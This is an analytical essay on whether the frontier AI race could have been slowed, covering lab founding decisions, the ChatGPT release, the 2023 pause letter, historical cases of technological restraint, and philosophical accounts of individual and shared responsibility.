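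Anthropic had finished training Claude that summer. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety. *The Atlantic* reports that a rumor that Anthropic was developing a chatbot had already spread inside OpenAI before ChatGPT's release. If that rumor was among the OpenAI executives' worries, Anthropic's existence helped start the race that the company had tried to prevent by holding Claude back. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that holding Claude back was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

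OpenAI's executives could easily have kept to their original schedule. They had little reason to think the decision mattered much, because some employees expected a chatbot built on a two-year-old model to seem boring. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that chatbots made AI an important commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money, and that this created the present competition.

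Keeping to the schedule would probably have delayed the race by only about four months, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft had also begun adding the technology behind GPT-4 to its products, including the Bing search engine, by October 2022. To delay the race by a year, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4 too, against the wishes of Microsoft, which had already invested $3 billion in the company.

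Other companies were also willing to release chatbots. Meta had released BlenderBot and Galactica in 2022, although BlenderBot flopped and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. Those failures are some evidence that only a successful product could start a race. But once any company had shown how many people wanted a good chatbot, its competitors would have followed. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* notes that the lead changed hands many times in the next three years, so several companies were clearly able to compete. The release of ChatGPT changed the industry more than any other event on this list, but a decision not to release it that November would probably have done little more than delay the race.

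### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

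The argument that someone else would have filled the gap is weaker here, because the letter asked every lab to stop. Few companies could train such models, partly because of the cost. Perrigo reports Amodei's estimates that training a frontier model cost up to $300 million in early 2024 and would soon cost about $1 billion. Chinese labs have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so for much of that period American labs could probably have paused for six months without losing their lead.

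Some lab leaders were also unusually open to government control. In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so a short pause would have barely disrupted the company's plans. In May he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis then signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Congress and the president could have responded with a licensing law, which might have slowed every American lab for much longer than six months.

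Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can find plenty of dangerous behavior to examine in current models. On this view, a pause is much more useful once models resemble the ones people fear.

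That is a good argument about research that needs advanced models, but it applies less well to other preparations. Training evaluators, writing laws, finding ways to verify limits and negotiating with China all take years, whatever the current models can do. If a law takes four years to pass and dangerous models are three and a half years away, a six-month pause at the start helps as much as one at the end. Amodei's plan now depends on evaluators, laws and negotiations that were barely ready when he proposed it.

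Some research would have benefited too. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had identified millions of "features" inside a version of Claude. Features are combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts. The model was in roughly the same class as GPT-4, so researchers could learn useful things from models of that kind.

An early pause would also have had drawbacks. Chips would have kept improving, so labs could have made up some of the lost time by training larger models afterward. And if six months had passed without any visible danger, the public might have paid less attention to the next warning.

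Whether a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile depends mostly on what governments would have done with the time. In the more than three years that followed without a pause, the American government passed almost no binding rules on frontier AI. A six-month pause would probably have made little difference by itself. The stronger case for acting in 2023 is that fewer companies and much less money stood in the way of a lasting law.

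### Technologies that rivals held back from

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. People who call the AI race inevitable often assume that competitors always develop a valuable technology if they can, and such cases count against that assumption. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, according to the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

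Restraint is difficult when there is a large gain from going first, and that gain can be small even when a technology is extremely valuable. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but a country that waited for another to cool the planet would still enjoy much of the benefit. Restraint is harder for AI companies because one that waits for another to build AGI may lose nearly everything.

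The project also sets out to find successes, so its list cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Comparing a few cases with different outcomes gives a better idea of what restraint requires.

| Technology | Gain from going first | Who had to hold back | Could others detect cheating? | Agreement about the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mostly scientific credit | Biologists, many with public funding | Often, from published results | Enough to justify caution | Short pause, then safety rules |
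| Human cloning, since 1997 | Small | Few skilled laboratories | Often, once a child was born | Very broad | No confirmed case |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, since 1987 | Moderate | A limited number of producers | Yes, from the atmosphere | Strong and growing | Nearly complete phaseout |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | A secret military advantage | Rival governments | Very hard | Broad, in public | Large secret program |
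| Frontier AI, 2023 | Potentially enormous | A few companies and governments | Partly, from large data centers | Disputed | No pause |

The closest precedent for scientists stopping their own work comes from research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments because altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the risk. The US government turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded.

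The scientists at Asilomar were competing more for discoveries than for money. Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, did not open until 1976, so the rules existed before large profits arrived. Rules made that early could survive a commercial race. In 1978, Harvard researchers trying to clone the human insulin gene had to do the experiment in a high-security laboratory in England. AI developers had a comparable period before ChatGPT, but they agreed much less on what the rules should be. Hassabis said in 2026 that leading scientists still would not agree on a short list of checks.

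Human cloning tempted few people to begin with. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, the cloned sheep they announced in 1997, and cloned animals often had serious defects. Parents had other ways to have children, and many countries banned the practice. Such restraint can be fragile when a single laboratory can break it, as happened with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. AI is easier to control in this respect, since no single scientist can pay for a frontier model.

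The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is more encouraging, because it restrained an established industry. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and later helped poorer countries pay to comply. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

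CFC producers could also sell substitutes, which made the agreement much less costly for them. The specialized systems that Hassabis wanted could play a similar role for AI, since they would let companies profit from new medicines without racing to AGI. But investors who expect AGI to do most human work would probably not accept them as a substitute.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons show that agreement about a danger is not enough. In 1972 its government signed a treaty banning such weapons, then built a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. An accidental release of anthrax in 1979 killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the government could hide the program inside ordinary biological research. The United States had already given up its offensive program, but the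 Soviet Union did not follow.

These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. Like the successful cases, frontier AI in 2023 had few developers, and large data centers are harder to hide than biological laboratories. But the expected prize was larger than in any of those cases, so an AI agreement would have needed better verification than Asilomar had and stronger penalties than the cloning bans imposed. The threat of a shared catastrophe should make developers more willing to comply, since they would also be protecting themselves, but only if they believe the threat is real.

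### Which turning points look open

OpenAI's founding is the most likely point at which a few people could have greatly slowed the race. Few groups were serious about AGI in 2015, and Google, the strongest of them, later kept a chatbot from the public. There also seems to have been a chance to slow the race in the spring of 2023, but only for governments or for all the leading labs acting together. Different decisions about DeepMind's sale, Anthropic's founding or the timing of ChatGPT seem unlikely to have made much difference, because other companies already had the money and the technology to continue.

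Alternatives that seem impossible when each decision is considered alone may have been possible if several decisions had gone differently. If Amodei's group had not founded Anthropic, and OpenAI had felt no pressure to release a chatbot early, Google might have had more time to build up its safety work before the public race began. Such a chain of events becomes harder to predict the further it departs from what happened.

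We can be fairly confident in the judgment about ChatGPT, because OpenAI and Microsoft already had specific plans for GPT-4. The judgment about OpenAI's founding is much less certain, because it depends on what Google would have done for years without its main challenger. A new chief executive or a bold Chinese company could have ended Google's caution at any time. Whether Congress would have passed a strong law in 2023 is just as uncertain.

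The historical record is incomplete. Both sides in Musk's lawsuit had reasons to choose emails that helped their case, and the founders often arranged to discuss important matters by phone. One account dates the quarrel between Musk and Page to 2013, and another dates it to 2015. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned how OpenAI had changed since its founding, and the verdict does not settle whether the world would have been safer without OpenAI.

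## What the structural explanation leaves to individuals

OpenAI's founders might have slowed the race a great deal by not starting a lab in 2015, but most later choices by a single person or company probably made little difference. Whether people could have changed the outcome does not settle whether they are to blame for their part in it. An engineer who helps release a badly tested model may be acting wrongly even if a colleague would have done the same. A founder who makes the race much worse through an honest mistake that few people would have avoided may deserve little blame.

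### Where one person can still change the race

Even in structural models, a leader's character can have some effect. In Polborn's model, for example, replacing the most reckless leader could make everyone safer. Early choices may matter too. In the race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who opened with an unsafe move were more likely to choose unsafe moves later.

Managers also decide how much power their safety reviewers have. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of problems. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its review team and published principles, but the reviewers lose the power to change decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Reviewers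 lose influence when short development cycles leave them little time, when they can advise but not stop a release, or when engineers, lawyers and policy staff each handle part of a problem and nobody is responsible for all of it.

An executive could restore some oversight without ending the race, for example by guaranteeing reviewers a minimum number of weeks or giving them the power to block a launch. Frimpong thinks some companies can keep strong ethical oversight under pressure. The study is better at describing how oversight weakens than at showing that competition is the cause, because all four companies faced intense competition and Frimpong had no company under less pressure to compare them with.

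### How competition selects leaders

Bolder people could replace cautious ones at AI labs if investors prefer leaders who release products quickly and worried employees resign. Frimpong mentions the departures of prominent ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI.

Suppose half of the people qualified to lead a lab are cautious and half are bold. Each year 30 percent of cautious leaders and 10 percent of bold ones lose or leave their jobs, and boards choose replacements without considering caution. In the long run, only a quarter of leaders will be cautious, although nobody's character has changed. If a government then replaced every leader with a cautious one, about half of the leaders would be bold after five years.

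These numbers are invented, but they show how the character of lab leaders could result partly from competition, and how replacing the leaders could still work for a while. Five years of more careful leadership would matter a great deal if labs built AGI during that time.

There is little sign so far that competition has removed cautious people from the top of the labs. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all helped found the companies they lead. Selection may have had more effect on who founded the labs. People who thought AGI was too dangerous to build did not start companies to build it. If a hundred people make honest guesses about the danger and the ten most optimistic start labs, lab leaders as a group will underrate the danger, even if the hundred guesses are right on average.

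Careful researchers may also leave a careless lab for a careful one, making the careful lab safer and the careless one more dangerous. In Polborn's model the least careful competitor determines the risk, so these moves would make the whole industry more dangerous. They would do less harm if losing staff pushed the careless lab to improve, as proponents of a race to the top hope.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

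An engineer offered a job making models more capable may think it pointless to refuse, because the lab would hire someone else. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Its main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job.

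Glover points out that a hired killer could make the same argument. But he judges actions by their consequences, so he can't reject the argument just because its conclusion is unpleasant. He also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. A full description of the scientist's choice is "taking the job when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it", and if everyone did that, the research would go on as before.

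His better reply is to count all the effects of refusing. One of them is that the employer may not find a replacement. If a successor would do the same work with 80 percent probability, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody will do it, so one-fifth of the expected effect remains. The result also depends on what the successor is like:

| If the engineer refuses | Share of the danger prevented |
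|---|---|
| A successor certainly does the same work | 0% |
| A successor does it with 80% probability | 20% |
| 80% probability, and the successor gets 10% less done | 28% |
| 80% probability, and the successor's work is 25% more dangerous | 0% |
| 80% probability, and the successor's work is 50% more dangerous | −20% |

In the last row, refusing makes things worse. At this rate of replacement, a careful engineer who takes the job reduces the danger only if the likely replacement's work would be over 25 percent more dangerous than their own.

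Glover argues that when many small actions add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, however hard that share is to notice. This would apply even to one-fifth of a small contribution. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as before.

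Suppose 1,000 researchers together bring AGI forward by a year, and an extra year of preparation would have lowered the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points. Each researcher's share of the speedup is only about nine hours. But with 8 billion people alive, the added risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths. That averages 400,000 per researcher, and even a fifth of that would be 80,000.

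The benefits of AGI count too. If it prevented half of the roughly 60 million annual deaths, having it a year earlier would save 30 million lives, or 30,000 for each researcher. By this count, building it a year earlier would be better only if waiting would lower the chance of extinction by less than about 0.4 percentage points. If someone else would otherwise do a researcher's work, the benefits and harms of that researcher's choice shrink by the same proportion, so being replaceable can't turn harmful work into good work unless the successor would be worse.

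Someone who turns down weapons research can also do more useful work, can criticize the research without looking like a hypocrite, and may make colleagues reconsider. The person who takes the job instead probably would not have done any of these things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he has since been invited to speak to current employees about his research. Glover accepts that an unknown scientist with a family to support and no other job might reasonably decide differently, but few AI engineers are in that position. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.

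One refusal can also lead to others, an effect that Glover calls a spiral. If each refusal led to half of another on average, one refusal would result in two, counting the first, and the remaining effect in the example would rise from 20 to 40 percent. The opposite spiral may be more common in AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses companies that race to create digital copies of human minds and justify mistreating the copies by pointing to competitors. The paper argues that if every company reasons this way, together they create the competition they fear. It places a special burden on the leading company not to contribute to such a race.

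Glover also considers whether it is unfair to leave the effort to others. If one person stops pushing a stalled car, the rest have to push harder, but if one person doesn't vote, voting becomes no harder for anyone else. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, replies that not doing one's share might be unfair even when it burdens nobody. AI developers don't need to settle that disagreement, because a lab that keeps racing makes caution harder for every other lab, as with the car.

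Some people would refuse dangerous work whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks it can lead them to put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. An expert who could make a dangerous lab much safer but stays away only to avoid being part of it might be making that mistake. Glover adds that we can admire someone's character without thinking they acted rightly. Likewise, the founder of a lab can be sincere and still have been wrong to found it.

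### The problem of many hands

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, so it may be hard to say who is to blame for releasing a dangerous one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Blaming only the organization treats its most and least responsible members alike, but blaming one person may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm.

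Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people responsible for a result if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse, because that other person could say the same, and so could the next, until nobody was responsible for something that people clearly did. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nobody else been ready to do it. So an engineer can share responsibility for a harm that would have happened anyway. This doesn't conflict with Glover's view, because Glover mainly asks what someone should do, whereas Thompson asks who must answer for it afterward.

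People who say "I had no choice" usually mean they didn't choose their options. In Thompson's example of an offshore oil spill, regulators may have had to let companies drill in deeper and riskier water, but they could still have made the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a lab leader who cannot stop the race still decides how much time testers get.

Ignorance is a poor excuse when the kind of mistake was predictable. Thompson requires managers to foresee only that strong incentives to finish quickly make errors more likely, not what the exact error will be. Executives who set a launch date to beat a rival's event, as OpenAI's reportedly did with GPT-4o, should expect testers to run short of time. Identifying who shortened the tests is also much easier than identifying who caused the race.

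A disaster can be far greater than the combined faults of everyone involved. Thompson proposes giving particular people the job of finding and repairing flaws in an organization's structure, so that they can be held accountable if they neglect it. They need both independence and inside knowledge, but inside knowledge is hard to get without becoming close to the people they oversee. Karpf sees this problem in Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

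Thompson criticizes the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for choosing not to assign individual blame. In his view, an analysis that neglects individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for people making later decisions. An investigation of an AI accident would have the same weakness if the investigators blamed the race between labs and never asked who had ignored a warning.

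### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible when harm results from many people following ordinary rules. Her main example is the clothing sweatshop. Factory owners often say they cannot afford better ventilation or time off because competitors would undercut them, and Young thinks this is often plausible. The usual remedy is a labor standard that binds every factory.

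Young uses the term "liability model" for blaming people whose voluntary actions caused a harm. She would keep it for owners who break the law or bosses who abuse workers. She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past. People can meet it only by acting together, and those with more power have more responsibility.

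In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eva Buddeberg applies Young's account to AI. Most of her examples involve exploited data workers, biased systems and the power of large companies, but she extends shared responsibility to AI's physical dangers. She thinks liability alone lets people use market competition as an excuse. In her view, developers, governments and users all have a part in fixing the problem, according to their power to act.

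Frontier labs have a weaker excuse than sweatshop owners. In Young's account, these owners are often small subcontractors close to bankruptcy, while the famous brands they supply usually make large profits. Anthropic could afford a delay, which makes it much more like the brands.

Young also moves away from blame, partly because nobody can trace each part of the harm to particular actions among thousands, and because accused people tend to become defensive. But in AI, a few dozen people made many of the most important decisions, and some of their emails are public. Her account fits a chatbot's customers well, but lab leaders can share the responsibility she describes and also deserve blame for particular decisions.

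Some philosophers think Young's model gives the wrong answers even in her own field. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down the guilt of American voters who continued the Iraq war by reelecting George W. Bush. Mattias Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. If participation isn't necessary, a government with no AI labs of its own could have a duty to help verify an agreement between countries that have them, provided it is able to help.

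### When structure becomes an excuse

Lab leaders profit from the race that they say traps them, and some of them helped start it. Kokotajlo told Mills that researchers and other employees who help scale up AI "are doing something wrong". He thinks the top companies should stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. He also described employees who keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" If those doubts are common, few people at the labs could claim to be unaware of the problem.

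Karpf argues that all three of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they became inconvenient. He objects most to industry self-regulation. He notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. Without such a requirement, he expects the labs' evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at Enron.

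Companies also create some of the pressure they cite. A founder who raises billions of dollars by promising rapid growth will later have investors who demand it. Those demands limit what the founder can do, but the founder chose to accept them. An employee who joined later, or a small lab trying to survive, can more plausibly claim to be trapped.

People who joined or founded labs to make them safer often reply that they did nothing wrong. That is a justification rather than an excuse, which admits that an action was wrong but denies some or all of the blame. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the 1980 article, the excuse "someone else would have done it" may become acceptable when combined with a justification such as "someone else would have done worse".

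Amodei offers a justification of this kind in his second essay on pacing. He argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. A careful lab could therefore make the whole industry safer. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes a similar decision by an employee. Carlsmith left a grantmaking organization in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He was uncertain, but argued that this might be his most useful contribution to AI safety, and said he would leave if his view of the risks or of his own usefulness changed enough.

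Insiders who could be replaced can take less credit for the good their work does, as well as less blame for the harm. If there was an 80 percent chance that Anthropic would have found someone equally good for a safety job, the person who took it adds only a fifth of the expected benefit. An employee can't fairly take full credit for safety work while dismissing capability work on the grounds that someone else would have done it.

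Amodei's argument also makes lab leaders more accountable. If the danger depends on developers' choices, he can't blame the race for everything Anthropic does. But he has partly answered Karpf on self-regulation by proposing laws in November that would let the government block releases, including Anthropic's.

### What competition explains and what it excuses

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage "could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners". That fear explains their conduct, but whether it excuses them depends on what they would have lost by being careful and how much harm they would have prevented.

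The fishing captains make the difference easier to see. A captain who would lose the boat by staying in port has a better excuse for sailing into a storm than one who would merely have a poor season. Neither could use the race as an excuse for campaigning against quotas that would let everyone stay home. For AI developers, the judgments might look like this:

| Conduct | Does competition explain it? | Does competition excuse it? |
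|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pause alone | Yes | Mostly, if pausing alone would prevent little harm |
| Cutting tests short to launch before a rival | Yes | Partly at best, because others bear much of the risk |
| Hiding a serious danger from the public | Sometimes | Hardly ever |
| Opposing a sound rule that would bind every rival | Partly | No |

Kokotajlo would probably reject the first row, and with serious reason. Unlike a captain, a lab may endanger billions of people who never agreed to the risk. Losing market share is a weak excuse for that. A lab has a better excuse if pausing would only leave the same work to someone more careless.

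Anyone who says "I would slow down if the others did" has a reason to support a rule that makes the others slow down. Supporting such a rule puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. Opposing one bill proves little, since the bill may be badly written. But a leader who opposes every binding rule, or supports only those that hurt competitors, can no longer use competition as an excuse.

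Governments have an even stronger duty to make such rules, because they can bind every company in their territory. They can cite foreign rivals as a reason not to go further, but then they have a duty to seek an agreement with those rivals.

Employees can support common rules too, and they have more power when they act together, because a lab may easily replace one engineer but not most of its staff. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back their chief executive. Employees could also use it to demand that their employer support a binding limit on the race.
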